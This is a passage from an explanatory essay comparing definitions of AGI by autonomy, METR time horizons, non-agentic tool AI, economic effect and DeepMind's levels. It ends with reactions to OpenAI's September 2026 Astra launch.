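Morris and colleagues argue that greater ability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but does not determine which level people choose. Even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, for instance, a learner may need to practise in an ordinary car, an enthusiast may enjoy driving one, and a driver may have to take over when the sensors fail. They conclude that people might build AGI and decide not to let it act autonomously, or might allow it different amounts of autonomy in different situations.

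Defining AGI by how much supervision a system actually gets creates a practical problem. Suppose a company's agent meets every condition in such a definition, including autonomy, and the company then adds a button that a person must press before each action. The agent would no longer count as AGI, even though the model has not changed.

The opposite view is that ability and autonomy cannot be fully separated, because a system can do some tasks only by acting alone. A driverless car, for example, has no time to ask permission to brake. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, a player has to discover the rules by trying things, so a system that could only answer questions about the game would be taking a different test. Human help also makes it hard to judge an agent's own ability on long projects. If a programmer corrects an agent's plan every ten minutes, the finished program shows what they can do together,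 but the agent might have got nowhere without her.

Morris and colleagues partly concede this. They say that the upper levels of autonomy may work well only if a system has certain abilities, such as asking for help at the right times. Their level 5 also assumes that the system can act as people intend without continuous oversight, an ability that doesn't depend on what its owner permits.

Most of the disagreement disappears if a definition requires the ability to work unaided but not permission to do so. A surgeon who can operate alone keeps that ability even if her hospital requires a second surgeon. Similarly, the approval button would not affect whether an agent met the definition, but an agent that needed the programmer's corrections would not meet it. Testers would have to let the system work without help, at least in a controlled setting. The definition could still leave out the ability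 to choose goals, since braking, exploring a game and finishing a long project require only a choice of means.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of how much an AI can do unaided is the time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It expresses an AI's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

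1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people take one hour and four hours, it counts as a two-hour task. For some tasks METR has to rely on estimates.
2. An AI model with suitable tools attempts each task six times.
3. Analysts fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
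4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

One way to write the curve is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 8 hours and β is 0.6, the model has a 78% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 22% chance on a 64-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is only 48 minutes. A model with a long 50% time horizon can therefore still fail often on much shorter tasks.

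The horizon of the best models was about an hour in March 2025, and Bloom and colleagues found that it had been doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate. METR's previous set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours, so it needed new ones. On these harder tasks, which have checkable answers, public models reach up to 27 hours.

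The growth rate is more certain than the horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

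Multiplying a task's length by the same factor does not always raise its difficulty by the same amount, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may have made early progress look faster than it was, but it cannot explain the growth since March 2025, when the horizon was already above 30 minutes.

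The hours in a 27-hour horizon describe how difficult a task is for a person. METR explicitly rejects the common interpretation that the AI can work alone for 27 hours, and an AI agent that succeeds is typically several times faster than a person. Short tasks also can't be added together to reach a long horizon. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, whereas a long task might be debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault.

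Nobody helps the agent during a test, so a success shows that it can choose its own means in that setting. It does not show that the agent can choose goals, because the goal comes with the task. It also does not show how much freedom an agent has when deployed. A company could require approval for every action of a model with a 27-hour horizon and let a much weaker model run unattended.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They mainly involve software, they come with clear instructions, and a program can score them. The human times come from people new to the project, so someone who knew the code might finish a two-hour task much faster. METR expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It has also found that agents do considerably worse when graders judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

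Records of work inside AI companies suggest the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's chart. One extrapolation gave an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. Naam says this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would make the internal figures about 12 and 9 minutes.

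This is a serious problem for the extrapolation but a smaller one for METR's measurements. METR's figure of 27 hours is for 50% success, not 80%. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. This suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours on OpenAI's work, which is still only roughly a tenth of METR's figure, though the models and tasks differ. The agents also failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models, so a single horizon doesn't capture a good deal of the variation even within one company.

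OpenAI's measure has an advantage for assessing autonomy because it records whether a person had to step in during real work, but it does not count the people who decided the work was worth doing.

### Advanced AI that is not an agent

Some researchers think that AI could become extremely capable without becoming an agent, and that this would be safer. Aguirre wants governments to prevent AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and to favour what he calls Tool AI. Tool AI can be very powerful as long as it does not combine all three and people can control it. A driverless car could qualify, because it is autonomous but narrow. So could a broad scientific assistant that works under close supervision.

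In 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed "comprehensive AI services" as an alternative to a single general agent. He imagined a large collection of systems that each do a limited job, such as translating a text, designing a component or testing a design. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection as a whole could learn to do almost anything, although no single part would have broad goals of its own. Drexler accepted that people could build general agents, but argued that they would not need them to get the benefits of very advanced AI.

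Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, wants to remove goals more thoroughly. In 2025, he and several colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would form theories to explain data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions and give a probability for each answer. The system could also restrain agents by estimating, before each action, the probability that it would cause serious harm. Other software would block the action if the estimate was too high.

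The usual objection is that agents would outcompete other systems. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that being able to act helps a system even at thinking, because it can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations are worth the time. A company that keeps a person in the loop also has to pay that person and wait for her decisions. Drexler's separate services would have trouble running a business or a long research project, because it is hard to divide up the work of remembering why earlier decisions were made and changing the plan as a whole. People could do this coordinating, but they would limit the speed of the whole collection, and if software did it, the collection would start to look like an agent.

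These objections concern what people will build, not whether a highly capable system has to be an agent. A program that answered any scientific question better than the best expert would be highly capable even if agents sold better. A definition that required autonomy would exclude this program, although people might use its answers to cure diseases or make new weapons.

A more awkward weakness of Bengio's proposal is that a good enough answering machine is easy to turn into an agent. Someone could write a short program that queries it for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carries out that action, feeds back the result and repeats. The answering machine would still have no goals, but the combined system would pursue one. Bengio's group would have to keep people from adding the short program, which is much easier to write than the answering machine.

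## Advanced AI defined by the work it does or the change it causes

Definitions by effect count a system as advanced because of the changes it causes, whether or not it understands anything, thinks like a person or acts alone. A program that only answered questions could qualify if it put thousands of analysts out of work. According to the essay *Beyond the Turing Test*, whether AI can "hold down a job" has replaced whether it can think as the key question.

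The case for this approach is mostly practical. Governments already count jobs, hours, wages and output, but there are no comparable statistics on understanding. A finance ministry forecasting tax revenue and a student choosing a career both need to know which work employers will still pay people to do, and they can learn little about that from a score on a puzzle test. Jobs also require abilities that benchmarks often leave out, such as remembering last month's decision or noticing that a customer is getting angry. The main difficulty is that jobs and wages depend on many things besides AI.

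### The employment test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". As Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes him, AI programs would pass by doing the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably would measure progress towards human-level AI. A job would count if machines could do it, even if employers still gave it to people.

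The test includes physical jobs as well as office jobs. Lecture slides by Nilsson list receptionists, financial examiners and computer programmers alongside housekeeping cleaners and roofers' helpers, so a machine without a body could do only some of them. The test also requires a wide range of abilities. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes it as harder than Ben Goertzel's "robot college student test", in which a robot has to enrol at a university, take classes as people do and earn a degree. The standard of skill is modest, though, because the machine only has to do the jobs "acceptably", meaning well enough that an employer would keep a worker who did the same.

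The fraction of jobs an AI system can do depends on how statisticians divide work into jobs. If a list has one entry for programmers and six for different kinds of cleaner, a system that can only write software can do a seventh of the jobs. If the list has six kinds of programmer and one of cleaner, the same system can do six-sevenths.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Michael Bhaskar proposed a more commercial test in 2023. As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe it, an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. The result would depend on luck and competition as well as ability. If 10,000 people ran the same system with the same business plan, they would compete away most of the profit, and nearly every copy would fail, even if a single copy running alone might have passed.

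### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's charter requires AGI to consist of "highly autonomous systems" and to "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" excludes a program that only answers questions, however much work it saves. "Outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans or set a limit on cost, so a system that did an accountant's work slightly better for a thousand times her salary would qualify. "Systems" is plural, so a thousand specialised programs might meet the definition together even if none of them was general. The definition also covers physical jobs such as building and nursing, which many later definitions leave out.

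"Most" is the hardest word to interpret. Suppose an economy has ten occupations and 100 workers, who all work the same hours. AI outperforms people in six of the occupations, all of them office jobs. Those six employ 40 of the workers and account for 55% of all wages.

| What "most" counts | Share of work at which AI is better | More than half? |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 60% | Yes |
| Hours | 40% | No |
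| Wages | 55% | Yes |
| Wages, after office pay has halved | 38% | No |

The last row shows why the year matters. Once AI can do office work cheaply, employers will probably pay people less for it. If AI halves pay in those occupations, their share of wages would fall to 27.5 / (27.5 + 45), or 38%, and the AI would no longer count as AGI.

Fixing a year solves this problem, but the result then depends on which year is chosen. In 1800 about three-quarters of American workers farmed, and fewer than 2% do now. Tractors, combine harvesters and other machines outdo people at most of the farm work of 1800, so by that year's standard machines met the economic part of the charter's definition long ago. If we use the current year instead, the standard keeps changing, because people and their wages shift to whatever work machines still do badly. AGI might then not arrive until hardly any such work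 was left. The charter doesn't specify a year or a way of counting.

Morris and colleagues reject definitions of advanced AI based on economic value alone because people value other things too, even if those are harder to measure. Prices also miss some benefits that economists would count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI gives American consumers $172 billion a year in value beyond what they pay for it, and most of the tools are free or nearly free. A test based on profit, like the $100 billion threshold in an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, would not count that value.

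### Transformative AI and powerful AI

Karnofsky defines transformative AI as AI that causes a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such an AI does not need to have a mind, be general-purpose or act autonomously. A system that only designed new materials could qualify if those materials changed the economy enough. However, people would have to use the AI on a huge scale, and someone would have to judge whether the change matched those earlier revolutions. Historians still argue about when the industrial revolution began, so people living through a change of this kind might not recognise it for decades.

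Researchers who want to forecast transformative AI therefore often substitute something easier to measure. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of the tasks humans are currently paid to do could be automated by AI. The median forecasts gave a 50% chance of reaching 90% of tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50 years, so a slightly stricter threshold doubled the wait. This share also measures AI's ability, so it could be very high before any revolution had taken place.

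The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey in which AI experts forecast AI's impact on society. It used a scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, that ranks technologies by this impact. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 in 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10, which makes the chance of a change at least as large as agriculture about one in three.

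Dario Amodei's "powerful AI" belongs to this family more by its purpose than by its wording. In an essay of 2024 about how AI could change the world, he described a system that:

- is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields;
- can use a computer in all the ways that a person working remotely can;
- completes tasks lasting days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when it needs to;
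- can control laboratory equipment and robots through a computer;
- runs as millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times faster than a person.

Amodei's criteria for powerful AI are nearly all abilities, and they combine breadth and autonomy with a comparison to exceptional people. The number of copies, however, depends on computer chips, so the same model could count as powerful AI at a company with an enormous data centre but not at one with a single server. Amodei also expected experiments, clinical trials and laws to slow even a very intelligent machine, so powerful AI could exist for years before it caused change on the scale Karnofsky had in mind.

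Published forecasts do not always distinguish between powerful AI, AGI and the full automation of cognitive labour. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) includes Amodei in a chart headed "Median AGI forecasts", with a caption about the full automation of most cognitive labour. Someone could expect powerful AI soon but the full automation of that labour much later.

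### Two questions, 69 years apart

A large survey of AI researchers shows how much the wording of an economic definition can matter. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They assigned them at random to different questions about when machines would outdo people at everything:

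- "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- "Full automation of labor" exists when, for every occupation, machines could do the work better and more cheaply than human workers.

For both questions, respondents had to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt. The combined forecast, which later writers often call the median, gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and a 50% chance that they could do every occupation by 2116.

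This is the wrong way round. If an occupation is a complicated task, or a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Full automation should then come no later than high-level machine intelligence. The gap was also not a peculiarity of 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first survey in the series, found the same pattern, and *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post by a former employee of AI Impacts, the project that runs the surveys, compares the dates:

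| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. One possibility is that respondents thought of physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task. This probably explains at most some of the gap. The survey also asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automatable, and the most common answers were computer and mathematical jobs, followed by scientific ones. Few respondents who saw physical work as the main obstacle would have given those answers.

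Respondents may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility, since "full automation of labor" sounds like something that has happened to workers, while "machine intelligence" sounds like a property of machines. Only the question about tasks also told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but the former employee doubts that most respondents read closely enough for this to affect their answers.

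The examples may have had more influence. Before being asked about every occupation, one group considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be especially hard to automate. The other group considered four tasks from a list of 39, such as folding laundry or building a website that processes payments. The most plausible explanation seems to be the former employee's best guess, that people imagine a "task" as narrow and well specified, whereas a job also includes vague responsibilities. If so, the researchers expected AI to manage every item in a job description decades before it could do the job. The post suggests checking whether people who happened to get harder example tasks also gave later dates.

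Even the format of the question had a large effect. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the years in which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and their answers implied an even chance of machines doing every task in 17 years. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, which implied 34 years. Nobody in that half gave a probability for a date as late as 2116, so the 2116 figure depends on extending a curve well beyond their answers. The former employee is comfortable treating "by 2116" as "maybe never".

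Later surveys have not produced a single agreed date. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the answers to its 2024 survey as "sooner than we thought". In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a much more precise definition. An AI system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the same article uses a different standard, describing AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

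The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the survey panel would agree that AGI by the more precise definition existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% between those years. This is later than the 2023 forecast for every task, although the new definition leaves out physical work. Part of the reason may be that the forecast was for the panel's agreement, which could come well after a system met the conditions.

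These dates all reflect opinion at the time, and recent forecasts have been too cautious. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected slower progress and that skilled general forecasters had done worse. In the 2026 survey, the median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured one at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed in May.

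### What AI can do and what people use it for

An AI system may be able to do work that it isn't used for. Respondents to a survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues estimated that AI could already automate 21.5% of paid human tasks in 2018. Employers were still paying people to do these tasks, so if the respondents were right, about a fifth of paid work could have been automated but had not been.

Companies have overestimated how quickly this gap would close. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026) reports that 32% of respondents to a global survey in 2025 expected AI to reduce the number of people their organisations employed. A year later, only 14% reported a reduction, and two-thirds reported little or no change because of AI. The share expecting reductions over the next year has still risen to 39%.

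If economists' forecasts are right, the US labour force participation rate in 2050 might not show whether AI had advanced quickly or slowly. This rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and it was 62.6% in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) describes a survey that included 69 leading economists, and InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) reports their forecasts. They expect a rate of 59.2% in 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 55.0% if it progresses rapidly. The range for rapid progress runs from 45.5% to 61.0%, which includes the forecast for slow progress.

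The effects are much larger inside the companies that build AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, which by their calculation means that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. A definition by effect could therefore classify the same model differently at Anthropic and at a typical company. For the economy as a whole, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds that economic definitions cannot settle whether current systems are AGI without evidence that AI is replacing labour.

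One way to avoid waiting for that evidence is to ask whether an employer would keep its workers or the AI if it could have only one. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as AI whose help with coding the leading AI company would keep if it had to give up either that help or its software engineers. Suppose the engineers alone could produce 100 units of software a month, the AI alone 110, and both together 300. The AI meets the definition because the company would keep it if forced to choose. But the company can keep both, and it would lose almost two-thirds of its output by firing the engineers. An Automated Coder could therefore exist without any engineers losing their jobs. Nobody can observe the forced choice, so the forecasters estimate how close AI is to meeting the definition from how much it speeds up engineers' work and from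 AI companies' revenue.

The cost that a definition allows also matters. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, AGI may cost up to five times as much as human labour. Few employers would pay that much for work that people could do almost as well, so AGI in this sense could exist while companies had good reasons not to use it. The definition of high-level machine intelligence avoids this problem by requiring machines to be cheaper than people.

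Defenders of definitions by effect can reply that we should measure the lag between what a system can do and the change it causes. Suppose a model reads medical scans as well as a radiologist, but the law requires a doctor to sign each report. The radiologist's salary and the patient's bill then depend on that law as much as on the model. A government that looked only at the model's test scores would steer students away from radiology too early. The lag can also reveal weaknesses that tests have missed. If managers could save a lot of money by using a system but don't use it, the reason may be that it fails in ways that only show up at work.

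There is a good argument for measuring use, but a definition based on use describes a society as much as a machine. The same model could be transformative in one country but not in a neighbouring one that had banned it. Some important effects also need hardly any adoption. One criminal using a model to break into hospital computers could do great harm in a year when employment figures did not change.

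## Where the definitions agree and where they come apart

Before there were capable machines, people seldom had to choose between these criteria, because they occur together in a healthy adult. A bookkeeper can also cook a meal, follow a film and find her way home from a strange town. She does all this without anyone directing each step, and she is conscious while she does it. When we notice one of these qualities in a person, we assume the others, and we are usually right. Anthony Aguirre told the podcast network TWiT that the combination of intelligence, generality and autonomy is "uniquely human" for now.

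Outside healthy adults, the qualities often come separately:

- Competence: AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins better than the best scientists and does nothing else.
- Breadth: a small language model, one of the examples in *Keep the Future Human*, will write about almost any subject, but it makes many mistakes and does nothing until someone types a question.
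- Independence: an auction bot, another of Aguirre's examples, can watch prices and place bids all night without supervision, though bidding is all it can do.
- A mind: a newborn kitten almost certainly feels cold and hunger, but it is blind, nearly helpless and good at hardly anything.
- An effect: the shipping container transformed world trade, and it is a steel box.

The kitten is the least clear-cut case, because an animal that feels hunger usually acts on it, and feeling is only one of the things people mean by a mind. Still, a person who meets a definition based on one of these qualities usually has the others too, but a machine may not, so anyone who wants a machine to have several of them has to specify each one.

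### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues tried to combine the criteria after reviewing nine definitions, which ranged from the Turing test to the claim that the language models of 2023 were already AGI. They concluded that a good definition should follow six principles:

1. Judge what a system can do, not the process by which it does it.
2. Require both breadth and good performance.
3. Require cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones.
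4. Ask what the system could do, whether or not anyone has put it to work.
5. Use tasks that people value in real life, even if they are harder to score.
6. Describe levels along the way instead of a single finishing line.

Their grid gives each system a level of performance and classes it as narrow or general. The examples date from 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
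|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Early rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
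| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None; this would be superintelligence |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so testers would compare a system's English prose only with prose by people who are fluent and literate in English. To be rated at a given level, a general system has to reach it on most cognitive tasks, and it may do better on some. ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple code in 2023, but Morris and colleagues classed it as Emerging because that was its level on most tasks.

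The grid's main advantage is that it puts several rival definitions on one scale. Morris and colleagues place the argument that AGI had arrived by 2023 at the Emerging level, most older definitions at Competent, and the threshold in OpenAI's charter at Exceptional. Two people who disagree about whether AGI exists might therefore agree about what a system can do and differ only about which level to call AGI.

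However, the scale can include these definitions partly because the six principles exclude others. The first principle rules out any definition that requires a mind, and the fourth rules out any that requires an effect on society. Someone who holds one of those views has no reason to accept the scale as common ground.

Morris and colleagues also left open which tasks a system must master and what share of them. They thought the share would be very high but below 100%, since we call people generally intelligent even though their abilities are uneven too. Testers would keep adding tasks, and a system would fail a level if they found tasks that people can typically do but it could not. According to the Chinese commentary *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would it take for AGI to have really arrived?"; 吴, 2026), Google DeepMind filled in part of the list in March 2026. It divided general intelligence into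 ten areas, including attention, learning, memory and social cognition, and offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five areas that existing benchmarks cover worst.

### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre rejects "human-level" as a definition because people differ too much for a single human level to exist, and because a machine may be far above people in some respects and far below them in others. He defines AGI by the overlap of autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Full AGI, which has all three, can do essentially every cognitive task at least as well as the top human experts, learn new skills and apply what it knows to new areas.

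Aguirre says that no human meets this standard. He compares full AGI to a large group of top experts combined into one. The essay's chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?* also names lower levels. In early 2025, it gave OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 as examples of "human-competitive" AI, and suggested that o3, with suitable tools, might be "expert-competitive" in mathematics, programming and some sciences.

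Aguirre's definition is meant to support a policy of imposing the strictest legal liability on developers of systems that combine all three properties, and lighter rules where one is missing. A modest personal assistant, for example, would escape the strictest rules because it is weak. He admits that people will disagree about whether AGI exists under any definition. His own leaves room for disagreement about each property, since someone has to decide how much autonomy, generality and intelligence counts as "high".

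Both schemes separate breadth from competence, which the phrase "human-level" combines. They disagree about autonomy. A program that only answers questions could reach the top of Morris and colleagues' grid if it were capable enough, but Aguirre would not call it AGI. They also require different levels of competence. Morris and colleagues think the usual meaning of AGI best matches the level of the median skilled adult, whereas Aguirre's full AGI starts at the level of a top expert.

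### Five cases under five definitions

One definition from each family is enough to show how far the verdicts can diverge:

- Mind-like: the system understands what its symbols mean, as Searle used the word.
- Human-level: it gets full marks on the ten abilities in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.
- Generality: it can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which is how ARC Prize defines AGI.
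- Autonomy: it does most of its task independently and needs people only for critical decisions, which is level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale.
- Effect: it outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, as OpenAI's charter requires.

| Case | Mind-like | Human-level | Generality | Autonomy | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | No | No | No | No | No |
| AlphaGo | No | No | No | Yes | No |
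| GPT-4 as a chatbot in 2023 | Disputed | No | No | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra working as an agent | Disputed | Not scored | Not shown | Yes | Not shown |
| One average adult | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Yes | No |

The calculator is the only case on which all five definitions agree, and they all exclude it. It is better than any person at arithmetic, but it cannot learn, it does one operation each time somebody presses a key, and arithmetic is a small part of paid work.

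AlphaGo plays one game better than almost anyone and can do nothing else, so it fails the tests of breadth. Hardly anyone would say that it understands what a game is. It passes the autonomy test, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate its autonomy at 3, but Aguirre uses it as an example of a capable but narrow and very controllable system. Both descriptions are accurate, because AlphaGo chooses its own moves but has no other way of affecting the world. Whether it is autonomous depends on whether autonomy means freedom within a task or freedom to go beyond it.

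GPT-4 had the breadth that AlphaGo lacks, but Hendrycks and colleagues gave it only 27%, with a zero for solving unfamiliar problems, so it was far from learning new skills as efficiently as people do. As a chatbot, it only responded to messages, and its users had to act on its answers themselves. Someone who accepts the Chinese room argument will say that it understood nothing. People who judge understanding by behaviour may disagree, and more test results would not settle the question.

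Astra passes the autonomy test easily. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, says it uses browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does, and carries out jobs with many steps. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes a task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Whether Astra meets the other definitions is less clear. GPT-5 is the latest model with published scores for the ten abilities. ARC Prize does not regard Astra's success at its games as proof of AGI. Nobody has compared Astra with workers across most of the economy.

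The oddest row is the average adult, who understands, learns and runs her own life but would probably fail the human-level test, because few people would get full marks on it.

She also fails the charter's test, as everyone would, because people do well at paid work by specialising. Suppose an economy has 500 occupations, and it takes two years to become as good as a typical worker in any one of them. She would need 251 × 2 = 502 years to match the workers in just over half of them, and she would still have to become better than they are. Even humanity as a whole would fail, because it cannot outperform itself. A machine exactly as capable as an average adult in every respect would therefore not be AGI by OpenAI's definition, though many people would readily call it human-level AI.

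Her place on Google DeepMind's grid depends on which tasks are on the list. If they are things nearly everyone does, such as holding a conversation or planning a day, she is around the 50th percentile and counts as Competent. If they are mostly specialist skills, such as reading X-rays or translating contracts, she is unskilled at most of them and counts as Emerging, the level that Morris and colleagues gave ChatGPT.

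At the other extreme, a machine that could do everything the best experts and craftsmen do, learn as fast as they can and work unaided would pass every test here except perhaps the one for a mind. Current systems fall between this machine and the calculator, where the choice of definition matters most.

### September 2026

OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report in The New Stack about a briefing where Greg Brockman told journalists that AGI was still a "gray, fuzzy thing", but that future observers might see Astra as the model that marked its arrival. When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era."

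Journalists disagreed about how much OpenAI had claimed. Franzen wrote that OpenAI said Astra probably marked the onset of AGI, and he quoted the charter's definition. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, Horne (2026) wrote that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI and that Brockman was giving his personal opinion.

In an interview before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman also praises Turing for replacing an undefined question with a test, and he agrees with the interviewer that what counts as AGI still seems unsettled. According to a Chinese summary of the interview by 卜, *Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”*, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. This prediction is hard to refute with any result for Astra, because it covers three models and leaves the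 threshold to "most people".

Jensen Huang was blunter, posting on 6 September that AGI had arrived and that getting from ChatGPT to Astra had taken only four years. 吴 points out that the post also mentioned the next batch of Nvidia chips and the Nvidia systems OpenAI had used to train the model. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, puts the numbers at more than 100,000 chips used and 400,000 to come. Huang therefore had a commercial reason to make the claim, though that doesn't make it false. His own earlier statement is a bigger problem. 吴 notes that he said on a podcast in March that he thought "we've achieved AGI", and if AGI already existed then, it did not arrive with a model that came out in September. In 2024 he had at least named a standard, saying that AGI might be five years away if it meant passing nearly every exam that people take.

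吴 distinguishes between saying that Astra is AGI and saying that we have entered the AGI era. Anyone who says that Astra is AGI should be able to state a definition and show that the model meets it. Saying that we have entered the AGI era is a much looser claim, a judgement about a period of history. Huang made the first kind of claim and Brockman mostly made the second, but AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, found that neither had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

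On 10 September AGI Society published its own comparison of Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed, including the Turing test, Nilsson's employment test and the "coffee test", in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Nobody had tried Astra on many of these tests. For the Turing test, for example, AGI Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models.

Where scores did exist, they varied widely:

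| Test | What it covers | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through a computer's command line | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | Office processes | 41.4% |

吴 concludes that Astra approaches or exceeds human ability when the rules are clear and someone can check the answer, but often fails when a process is long and the goal is vague. The uneven scores in the table fit that pattern but can't prove it alone. We would need human scores on the same tasks to know where Astra falls short of people. The tests differ in difficulty, so a score of 41% could be above or below what people would get. Most adults would score zero on FrontierMath Tier 4, while an experienced office clerk might do well on AutomationBench.

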